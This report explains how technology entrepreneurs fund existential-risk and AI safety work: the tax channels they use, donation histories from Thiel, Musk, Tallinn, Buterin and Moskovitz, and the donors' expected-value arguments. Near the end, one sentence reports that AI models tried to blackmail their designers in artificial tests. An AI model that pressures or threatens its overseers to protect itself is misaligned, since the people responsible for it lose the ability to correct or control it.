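# How technology entrepreneurs and their companies fund work on existential risk: motives, money and employer matching

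## What existential-risk organisations are and how donors pay them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) beyond human control. Since about 2000, a small field of nonprofits and university centres has grown up to study these risks, funded mostly by people who made their fortunes in technology. Recently, staff at AI companies have begun to donate too, and their employers add to their donations.

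The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. He defines it as a risk that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* reproduces this definition. The second part covers futures where people survive, for example under a permanent world dictatorship. It is harder to apply, because someone has to decide what humanity's potential was. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the rival definitions and does not treat the matter as settled. One can measure the loss in potential or in expected value, and must also choose which kind of probability to use.

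"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term. Some writers mean much the same by it. Others, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), include disasters like the Second World War, which did enormous damage without changing humanity's long-term course. (Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.)

### The organisations

In 2014 Open Philanthropy listed seven organisations that worked on these risks in general, and the two largest had budgets of about $1.1 million a year each. One of the two was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is free-standing. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans, but from 2005 it worked on the dangers of such AI instead. The Centre for the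 Study of Existential Risk, also on the 2014 list, does its research inside the University of Cambridge.

Organisations that test AI companies' systems for dangerous abilities came later. Paul Christiano, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left to found the Alignment Research Center. According to Campos and Schiff, the center incubated a testing organisation, which is now a separate nonprofit called METR. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, is best known for advocacy, above all for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

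Coefficient Giving is the field's main grantmaker. Its staff look for organisations worth funding, investigate them and recommend grants. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, the couple also covered the grantmaker's running costs.

Funding for existential-risk work is only one part of philanthropy on AI, and an unusual one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) found that technology billionaires were more likely to fund useful applications of AI than work on its dangers. Older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur did fund work on dangers, but mostly on present harms such as racial bias in facial recognition. The article presents Moskovitz, Tuna and Elon Musk as exceptions among technology billionaires.

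### Effective altruism

Many of the field's donors and staff belong to, or borrow from, effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Campos and Schiff trace the movement's roots to utilitarian philosophy and say it merged in the 2010s with an older internet subculture devoted to clear reasoning and the far future.

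The most characteristic question in this kind of giving is what would have happened without the gift, known as the counterfactual. If a researcher wins a grant for work that ten other teams are already pursuing, the grant's effect is much smaller than her published results suggest, because another team would probably have found the same things.

In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, Tuna recalled that when the couple began giving, most advisers told them to follow their passions. This advice did not help them much, so they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to build a research and grantmaking staff that other donors could use too.

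### The channels

A donor can reach the same charity by several routes. US law treats them very differently.

| Channel | Who chooses the recipient | What the public can see | When a charity must get the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | The donor | The charity's annual return, usually without donors' names | At once |
| Private foundation | The foundation's board, where the donor often sits | An annual return with contributors' names and grants | At least 5% of assets each year |
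| Limited liability company | The owner | Very little, apart from lobbying and campaign reports | No deadline |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsoring charity in law, the donor in practice | The sponsor's return, usually without donors' names | No deadline |
| Regranting fund | People to whom a donor hands a budget | Depends on the entity that pays | Depends on the entity that pays |
| Employer match | The employee, within company rules | Little if the company pays directly, a public return if its foundation pays | When the company's rules say |
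| Challenge match | The donor picks the charity, and other givers determine how much it gets | What the donor or charity announces | After others have given |

According to *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, guidance from the US tax authority (the IRS), a charity generally need not reveal who its contributors are. Private foundations are an exception, and anyone can look up the names of their contributors.

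Foundations also face the strictest rules on spending. One with $1 billion in assets has to pay out roughly $50 million a year. But DeVaan and Collins point out in *Will New Laws Force More Payout?* that transfers to a donor-advised fund count towards this amount, so a foundation can meet its quota before any working charity has received a dollar. A limit on shareholdings may matter more to company founders. A foundation generally cannot hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares for long, according to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. It has five years, sometimes ten, to sell the excess, and then faces a 200% tax on any excess it still holds.

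That helps to explain why Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose a limited liability company in 2015, when they promised 99% of their Facebook shares. Such a company can invest, give to charity and lobby as its owners please. A tax lawyer in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using For-Profits to Funnel Big Sums to Charities Raises Transparency Concerns* says it gives them "absolute control and complete privacy". However, the owners generally get no charitable deduction until the company gives to a nonprofit. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article notes that the law would also let owners close the company and take the assets back, though it does not suggest that Chan and Zuckerberg intend to.

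A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives up the money permanently, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. According to the IRS's *Donor advised funds*, the sponsor has legal control of the account and the donor only advises. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026) reports general agreement that sponsors follow the advice with few exceptions. It also reports that about 1.8 million accounts held $282.9 billion in 2023 and paid out $54.8 billion. That is nearly a fifth of assets, far above the foundations' 5%, but it is an average across all accounts in the country, and a single account can go years without paying out anything.

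Large donors often give through several channels. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* describes three that Moskovitz and Tuna use for their giving, namely a private foundation, an investment company that passes its net earnings to the foundation, and an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* also lists a public charity and a political arm among the entities that pay the grants its staff recommend. The foundation's public return therefore covers only part of the money.

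Regranting lets more people decide who receives a donor's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has described giving about 40 "speculators" a combined budget of roughly $20 million for quick grants. An applicant needs one of these grants to be sure of consideration in the main funding round, so the speculators also act as gatekeepers. Tallinn still influences the process, and he supplied written guidance on priorities for the 2026 round, in which the fund expects to distribute $20–40 million.

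In an employer match, a company promises to add its own gift to an employee's donation to a charity of their choice, at a set ratio and up to a limit. Most matches are in cash, but at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, both gifts can be in shares. From 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, a corporation can deduct only the part of its giving above 1% of its taxable income, and generally only up to 10% of that income. A company with no taxable profit gets no deduction that year, though it can carry some forward.

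In a challenge match, a wealthy donor rather than an employer offers to match what other people give to a charity, usually during a fundraising drive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced such pledges to its grant rounds in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). If the match is one-to-one, a charity receives the whole of a $100,000 pledge only once other donors have given $100,000. According to the fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the aims include bringing in more donors and deferring to them, to some extent, on how much a charity should get.

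It is harder to tell than the offer implies whether a match is counterfactual, meaning that the matching money would not otherwise have gone to that charity. The fund describes its pledges as another way to structure money that it would have given as an ordinary grant. It may well give nothing to a charity that raises nothing, but a charity that meets the target might get no more from the fund than it would have from an ordinary grant.

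### Why donors give shares

Technology donors hold most of their wealth in shares, and US tax law favours gifts of shares that have risen in value. Donors who give these shares to a charity avoid the tax on the gain that they would owe if they sold them. If they have held the shares for more than a year, they can generally also deduct the full market value, according to the IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* (2025).

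Suppose an employee paid $10,000 for shares that are now worth $100,000, and pays the 20% top rate on long-term gains given in the IRS's *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*. If she sells, she owes $18,000 on the $90,000 gain and has $82,000 left for the charity. Deducting that gift saves her $28,700 in income tax, at the 35 cents per dollar to which Congress has limited top earners since the start of 2026. If she gives the shares themselves, the charity gets $100,000 and she saves $35,000. The charity is $18,000 better off and she is $6,300 better off, with the Treasury covering the difference. (The sums leave out state taxes, the separate tax on investment income and a new rule that disallows the first slice of giving, equal to 0.5% of income.)

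Donors can deduct gifts of such shares only up to 30% of their income in a year if the shares go to a public charity, or 20% if they go to a typical private foundation, and can carry the excess forward for five years. Another limit matters more to the staff of a start-up whose shares do not yet trade on a market. Donors who give untraded shares to most private foundations can deduct only what they paid for them, which is $10,000 in the example. This limit does not apply to gifts to a donor-advised fund, because the fund's sponsor counts as a public charity, so anyone who wants to give before the company goes public has a strong reason to use one.

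### Charity and politics

Donors who worry about AI often want new laws, but tax rules limit charities' political activity. Charities, including foundations, may not take part in election campaigns. Public charities may lobby a little, but private foundations may not lobby at all. Companies do not face these tax restrictions, as Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, told Connecticut Public (2015) when Chan and Zuckerberg announced their company.

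Social welfare organisations, known in the US as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, sit between charities and campaign groups. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article, they may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as campaigning is not their primary activity. Their donors get no charitable deduction but usually keep their privacy. The Coefficient Giving Action Fund is one such organisation. Donors to political organisations whose main business is elections have less privacy, because the IRS requires some of these organisations to name anyone who gives $200 or more in a year. A donor with strong views on AI can pay for research through a charity, lobbying through a 501(c)(4) and support for candidates through a campaign group. Only the research money is charitable giving, so a total that combines all three overstates how much the donor gave to charity.

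### What people dispute

There are three recurring disputes about this money. The first is why these donors give, since fear for humanity's future, a wish for influence and business interests could each lead to the same donation. The second is whether a few donors decide which questions researchers study by choosing what to fund. Tallinn's written priorities and the seats that Moskovitz and Tuna hold on Coefficient Giving's board make this a reasonable question. The third is whether recipients can stay independent, choosing their questions and publishing their findings regardless of what their funders gain or lose. This is most pressing for an organisation that has to judge an AI company while depending on gifts of that company's shares.

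## Who has given what since 2000

To judge any of these disputes, we need to know what the donors gave, which is often hard to establish. Some donors announce a sum and pay only part of it. Others give shares or cryptocurrency, and a charity that sells a large holding may get far less than its face value (the number of units times the day's price). A single gift can therefore have three figures: the amount pledged, the face value of the assets, and the amount the charity received.

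### The first donors

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the leading early donor. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he began donating to the institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, between 2004 and 2009. In the same period, the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

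In late 2010 Thiel tried to get other rich people to donate. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* describes an event where he offered to match his guests' gifts to eight organisations, dollar for dollar, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. The reporter guessed that 200 people came, so the offer could have cost Thiel at most $1.6 million, including up to $200,000 for the Singularity Institute. Existential risk was one of several unusual causes he liked, and the other seven organisations included groups working on life extension and on floating cities.

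The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, which it classes as a past contributor because the foundation gave less than $500 in the five years to April 2026. The same page lists $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a later donor, which is almost ten times as much.

Jaan Tallinn, of Skype, helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute two years later. His direct gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come to $1,631,447, within $5,000 of the Thiel Foundation's total. But Tallinn kept giving, and in 2019 he began to give through the Survival and Flourishing Fund as well. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the donation platform Manifund, reports that the fund has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants. This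 includes $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, nearly all of it from Tallinn.

### Musk's gift and Musk's pledge

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made two large commitments in 2015. The first was $10 million for the Future of Life Institute, which was less than a year old. On its *Finances* page, the institute describes this as seed funding for the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

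The gift drew a lot of attention but was small next to other philanthropy on AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) counted publicly announced gifts by nine wealthy donors since 2015. Musk's accounted for less than 2% of the total and was the only one to go to a catastrophic-risk organisation. The financier Stephen Schwarzman had just given $350 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a new computing college.

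The institute received $2.1 million in contributions from all donors in 2015, not $10 million, and $10.4 million over the four years from 2015 to 2018, according to the tax filings summarised in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Musk may have paid in instalments, and some of the money may have reached researchers by another route, such as a donor-advised fund. The summaries do not name donors, so they do not show whether either happened.

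The second commitment was far larger. In December 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, which was then entirely a nonprofit. Campos and Schiff describe the $1 billion as a donation, but OpenAI stated in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from its other donors. The total is roughly $135 million, so counting the pledge as cash overstates the gift about sevenfold. Campos and Schiff's broader point, that the new money far exceeded earlier giving in the field, probably still holds, since by one estimate total spending on AI safety in 2017 was only about $9 million. But it is debatable whether a donation to OpenAI counts as spending on safety at all, because OpenAI set out to build AI itself.

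### Open Philanthropy's AI programme

The steady money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy. According to Campos and Schiff, Holden Karnofsky built up an AI risk programme there from 2016, and by 2023 it had made $330 million in grants, only about 12% of everything Open Philanthropy had given. Recipients that had relied on small donations a few years earlier could now train young researchers, run conferences and start new organisations.

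A few large grants made up much of Open Philanthropy's AI funding. Half of its AI grants were under about $257,000, but the average was $1.67 million. The large grants included $11 million over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and $6.9 million for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Open Philanthropy also supplied $5 million of a $20 million safety programme at the National Science Foundation, so some of the money for this government programme came from Moskovitz. The most disputed grant was $30 million to OpenAI. Critics say it helped to speed up the technology that Open Philanthropy's AI grants were meant to make safe.

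Yearly totals from this period are a poor guide to trends because Open Philanthropy often awarded several years of money at once and recorded the whole sum in the first year. The totals fell from about $73 million in 2022 to about $46 million in 2023, but a recipient's spending could rise in a year when recorded grants fell.

### Buterin's tokens

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency with a face value of about $665 million. The institute had raised $481,825 from all its donors the year before. It says the gift was unconditional and that Buterin has no role in its decisions.

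Face value is a particularly bad measure for gifts like this. In May of that year Buterin also gave more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins, a currency that began as a joke, along with other such tokens, to a Covid relief fund in India. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, reported an estimated worth of $1.2 billion. That is about two thousandths of a cent per coin. Some people were buying some coins at that price, but nobody was ready to buy 50 trillion. A charity that starts to sell pushes the price down, and it may have to sell over many months while the market moves.

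The Future of Life Institute's filings record losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022, which leaves about $450 million of the face value of the gift it received. Its net assets fell by a further $61 million in 2022 that its income and spending do not explain. Such gaps usually reflect a fall in the value of assets that an organisation still holds. If so, the realised value was nearer $390 million. The institute therefore lost between a third and two-fifths of the face value, but the gift was still one of the largest in the history of the field.

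Most of Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute presumably moved to a separate legal entity in 2022. The institute reported $379.0 million in expenses that year, compared with $16.1 million the year before, and ended the year with net assets of only $11.6 million. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, did little fundraising, and covered the shortfall from an endowment that it says is part of Buterin's gift. Its own total assets at the end of 2024 were $6.3 million, too little to cover that shortfall. The public record of its grants is also incomplete. Its accounts for 2025 show $26.7 million in grants to charities, but Manifund found that its published list for that year has only eight grants, worth $7.08 million.

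### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By August it had awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects, nearly half of what Open Philanthropy spent on the subject in all of 2022. The awards included $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit; $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell; and $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers on when machines would outperform people.

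FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud against FTX's customers.

Many recipients had to return gifts that had arrived after 11 August, because US law allows a bankrupt company's estate to reclaim certain payments from the period before the filing and share them among creditors. A charity that never receives a promised grant has to cancel its plans, but one that has to repay a grant may already have spent the money on salaries.

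The $32 million counts awards, so it is an upper limit on what the fund paid and recipients kept. Nobody has published the actual total. The fund's website is now offline, but Manifund uses an archived copy as one of the sources for Trace, its database of AI safety grants. Some of the grants listed there may never have been paid or may have gone back to the estate, so adding up the entries could overstate what recipients kept. Alameda Research, FTX's sister trading firm, still appears among the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's past donors, with $132,226.

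### Giving in 2025 and 2026

After FTX collapsed, the field depended on Moskovitz and Tuna more than ever, and they raised their giving sharply. Coefficient Giving's Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025, about as much as Open Philanthropy had awarded for AI up to 2023. A second fund, for global catastrophic risks more broadly, lists 43 grants worth $85.0 million.

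The group planned to give about $1 billion for work on catastrophic risks in 2026. Manifund found only $286.9 million of 2026 grants in the two funds' public lists that autumn, but the lists leave out some of the largest awards, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. These and a $10 million grant for a new institute bring the known total to about $527 million. The rest may be unpublished grants, or the group may fall short of its plan.

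Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $8.6 million received from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and $26.1 million in 2026, of which $22.7 million came in a single grant that October.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million in 2025, in 88 grants. About $29.4 million of it, or 86%, went to organisations that work on AI. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, and other global catastrophic risks about $0.2 million. The remaining $2.1 million or so covered other subjects, including fertility, longevity and forecasting. The amounts for each subject are midpoints, because some recipients work on more than one. The AI figure could be anywhere from $28.2 million to $30.6 million.

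In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder, and the main round grew to $63.1 million, with $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. The fund had expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in that round, so the total was more than twice the top of that range. The fund later withdrew one recommendation after learning of the recipient's public statements, and it has revised the total down by about $1.4 million since the announcement.

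The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, may eventually outgrow all of these funders. It took its present form in 2025. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) values its 26% stake in the company at about $130 billion. This is again a face value, since selling the whole stake quickly would lower the price. But selling 1% of the stake at that valuation would raise $1.3 billion, more than Coefficient Giving planned to give in 2026.

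So far the foundation has paid out very little of this. By late September 2026 it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, mostly for other subjects such as curing diseases, and had disbursed nearly $200 million. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its term for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. According to Manifund, it had not published a list of recipients by 1 November. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the money will go to work on catastrophic risks.

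Several smaller funders also planned to give much more in 2026 than in 2025. Manifund expects Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, to move about $200 million, up from $60 million, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, to move $100 million, up from $30 million. Both figures rest on the organisations' own targets, and Longview has since taken down the page that gave its target. Funders in this field sometimes fail to meet their targets. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund saw no sign that it had given the money, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

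| Donor and recipient | Pledged or planned | Face value of assets | Paid, awarded or realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel Foundation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | – | – | $1.6 million |
| Tallinn to the same institute, direct gifts only | – | – | $1.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2019–2026 (Tallinn, with Moskovitz from 2026) | – | – | About $216 million organised, some perhaps still unpaid |
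| Musk to the Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $10 million | – | Unclear. The institute received $10.4 million from all donors in 2015–2018 |
| Musk and others to OpenAI, 2015 | $1 billion | – | Under $45 million from Musk, over $90 million from the others |
| Moskovitz and Tuna through Open Philanthropy, AI grants to 2023 | – | – | About $330 million awarded |
| Coefficient Giving's AI fund, 2025 | – | – | $324.3 million awarded |
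| Coefficient Giving, catastrophic risks, 2026 | About $1 billion | – | About $527 million in known awards by the autumn |
| Buterin to the Future of Life Institute, 2021 | – | About $665 million | Roughly $390–450 million |
| FTX Future Fund to AI safety, 2022 | About $32 million | – | Unknown, and recipients returned part of it |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes, to September 2026 | $815 million | About $130 billion | Nearly $200 million |
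| Navigation Fund to AI safety | $20 million a year | – | No sign of giving on that scale |

The rows can't be added up to get a total for the field, because some overlap, some include causes other than existential risk, and an award can take years to be paid out.

### The largest funder's share

We can roughly estimate how much of the field depends on Moskovitz and Tuna by dividing their grantmaker's AI spending by the combined spending of the funders whose giving is visible.

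The visible funders for 2023 are Open Philanthropy with about $46 million (57% of the total), the Survival and Flourishing Fund with about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, with about $4 million. For 2025, Manifund gives figures for eight funders, totaling $566 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of that, or 72%.

Coefficient Giving's share probably rose, but the size of the increase, 15 percentage points, depends on what one counts. The 2025 list has more funders than the 2023 list, and if one keeps only the three from 2023, the 2025 share is 92%. The $409 million also includes all of Coefficient Giving's broader catastrophic-risk fund. Without that fund, the share among all eight funders falls to 67%.

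Both figures leave out most private gifts from individuals and much of what universities and AI companies spend on safety research. A rough estimate for 2023 put safety work inside four AI companies at $32 million and academic work at $11 million. Including those amounts lowers Open Philanthropy's share that year to 37%. This broader measure better shows who pays for AI safety research in general, but the narrower one is more relevant to a nonprofit that needs a grant, since a nonprofit cannot apply for a company's internal budget.

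The records are also late and incomplete. Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* compiles grants from funders linked to effective altruism. A reader pointed out that the database of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, might be missing as much as half of the organization's catastrophic-risk spending for 2025. The database has gained entries since then, but Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and training people for the field, which is more than the database lists for its whole AI fund. Some money also gets counted twice, when one funder gives it to another that passes it on.

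Under plans for 2026, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about 54%, mainly because Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million. Gifts linked to Anthropic could lower the share further. These are forecasts, and the OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for one of the two largest sums, has not yet named its grantees.

### Few fortunes, sharp swings and a turn to AI

A grant applicant in 2026 can approach many more funds than in 2016, but the money often comes from the same people. Moskovitz supplied 46% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. He and Tallinn both back Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give about $45 million in its first round. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and began making grants on a large scale in 2026, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August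 2026, got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Exceptions include Astralis, a foundation in Britain and Sweden that pools money from more than a dozen donors and says that none of them dominates, and the German technology investor Jan Beckers, who has committed €50 million over three to seven years.

Most of the fortunes come from a single company or cryptocurrency. Moskovitz's comes mainly from Facebook, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI. Cryptocurrency has been just as important for some recipients. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* lists donors who have given at least $500,000. The list starts with an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021, and it also includes Buterin, McCaleb and two more anonymous Ethereum investors, one from 2017 and one from 2026. The earlier gifts came during or just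 after booms in cryptocurrency prices. Such donors can suddenly afford to give a great deal, but a charity can't know whether they will be able to do it again.

Contributions to the Future of Life Institute fluctuated the most, rising from under half a million dollars in 2020 to $670.5 million in 2021 and then falling to $21,898 in 2022. An endowment can smooth out such swings, but only an organisation that receives far more than it needs can build one. The FTX grantees had no endowment. Coefficient Giving's funding has been steadier, but it has still grown abruptly enough that small organisations must decide whether to hire for a budget that might not last.

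Funding has also shifted from catastrophic risks in general to AI. Earlier rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more to work on nuclear war and on preparing for disasters of any kind. In the discussion of his figures, Jacco found that Open Philanthropy's AI funding had grown while its funding for other long-term risks stayed about level with the previous five years, which suggests that AI did not take money from the rest of the field. A reader objected that this did not fit the decline of the best-known general groups. ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global disaster, had cut back massively. The Cambridge centre and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had both shrunk, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had closed, though not explicitly for lack of money.

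Both may be right. Jacco's numbers cover only Open Philanthropy, and its other long-term category consists mainly of work on pandemics. If biosecurity funding holds steady, the total can stay level while groups that study several risks at once lose their funding. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, work on all catastrophic risks other than AI and biology received a total of between $30,000 and $292,000.

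## The donors' case for their giving

These donors fund work on existential risk rather than hospitals, universities or malaria nets mainly because almost nobody else has a strong incentive to pay for protection against such risks.

### Why markets and governments underpay

Economists define a public good as something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that a supplier cannot withhold from people who do not pay. Safety from extinction fits the definition. A company that prevented a deadly pandemic could not charge the people it saved, so it would make little profit. Governments can tax people to pay for public goods, but each government answers only to its own voters. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if the US pays to lower the risk of extinction, roughly 96% of the living people it protects are in other countries. Each government therefore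 has some reason to wait for another to pay.

In 2014 Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, made a public-good argument for reducing global catastrophic risk, though he did not use the term. He wrote in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* that many of the beneficiaries are future generations, who cannot hold today's institutions to account, and that people alive now each gain so little that no group has much reason to lobby for protection. He also cited the political scientist Rob Reich, who argues that philanthropy is unusually well suited to long time horizons.

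Governments do fund some of this work, though. Moskovitz and Tuna considered asteroids early on, but their researchers concluded that "NASA has this covered" (Cha, 2014, *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*). NASA had by then tracked 93% of the nearby asteroids large enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe. The US government also spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012. Berger still thought biosecurity was the most promising of the causes he compared, partly because a small amount of private money might influence how the government spent its much larger budget.

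He was less worried about natural disasters in general. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4% chance of surviving for 300,000 years, roughly the age of the species, so the natural risk is probably much lower. Berger acknowledged that this inference is open to doubt, because only a species that survived could make it. Humanity has no such track record with engineered viruses or advanced AI.

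### A worked example

Donors in this field usually compare grants by expected value, which is the size of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates this with two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 deaths, and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The grantmaker regards them as equally promising because each would prevent 500 deaths on average, at $2,000 per death prevented.

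Suppose a $10 million grant lowers the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so the grant prevents 8,000 deaths on average, at $1,250 each. This makes it more cost-effective than the grants above, even if the donor gives no weight to future generations.

The result depends on the assumption that the grant lowers the risk by one in a million. If the true figure is one in a billion, the grant prevents eight deaths on average, at $1.25 million each. Counting another 100 billion future people, or about 770 years of births at today's rate, lowers the cost to about $93,000 per life, which may still be too high. To bring it back to $2,000, the donor would have to count around 5 trillion people.

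Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction or distinguish it from a change of one in a billion. Berger conceded that a philanthropist would struggle to know whether such work was making any difference. He leaned towards the view of most AI researchers, who did not then see powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and he ranked AI below biosecurity and research on artificially cooling the planet. His colleague Holden Karnofsky disagreed in a note added to the same post. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify the work even if it had a low probability of making a difference. Open Philanthropy's later spending followed Karnofsky's view.

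Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. It treats this as a practical reason to sometimes prefer a safer grant to a riskier one with a higher estimated value.

### Neglect

The first few million dollars in a new field can go to its best projects, and later donors choose among what is left. A dollar should therefore do more good in a neglected field than in a crowded one, if the problems are equally serious and equally hard to solve.

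Philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the grantmaker Coefficient Giving estimates that this was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, in line with the $566 million that Manifund counted from eight funders in 2025.

The ratio does not show that AI safety could use 20 times as much money well. Cutting emissions means rebuilding much of the world's energy system, whereas AI safety work is largely research and advocacy, and a limited number of people are ready to do it. Coefficient Giving makes a more direct claim in an appeal for new donors. It estimates that it can typically offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

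Some of that advantage comes from limits on what Good Ventures can do. It may decline to fund some conservative policy groups, for example, and European groups benefit from having European donors. Many recipients also want less than half their money to come from any one source. If such a group has reached its limit, a dollar from someone else can let it accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

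Neglect is a weaker reason to fund work on AI risk than it was in 2014, when Berger knew of no catastrophic risk except climate change and nuclear war that attracted more than single-digit millions of dollars a year from philanthropists. AI risk now attracts hundreds of millions. A donor who cared only about neglect would probably look at nuclear war or food supplies after a disaster, which received almost nothing in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, also recommends work on biological risk to private donors, partly because governments failed to act even after COVID-19.

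The donors answer that the danger from AI has also grown. In 2025 Coefficient Giving pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the company's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse, and that other models had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests.

### Early, risky bets

In a 2016 post, Open Philanthropy said it was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. A few large successes would have to make up for many failures, as they do in venture capital. A donor spending their own fortune has to persuade almost nobody to accept such a record, while elected officials would find it hard to defend to voters, and company managers to shareholders.

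Coefficient Giving supports this with famous cases. The Rockefeller Foundation funded a new kind of agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which the grantmaker credits with saving roughly a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded the research behind the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment avoided it. These cases show that a risky gift can do enormous good, but they don't show how often that happens, because the many gifts that achieved nothing are rarely written up.

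The grantmaker also lists its disappointments. After COVID-19 it backed advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed public funding never arrived. Its work on gene drives, a way of spreading altered genes through mosquito populations, has not yet saved anyone from malaria.

Success is harder to recognise in existential risk work than in medicine, where doctors could see polio disappearing. Nobody can observe an extinction that did not happen, so donors have to rely on intermediate signs. Coefficient Giving cites Cybench, a test of AI systems' hacking abilities that it helped fund and that evaluators now use before companies release new models. It also cites Redwood Research, whose early work the UK AI Security Institute has taken up. These signs show that others found the work useful, which is some evidence that it made AI safer.

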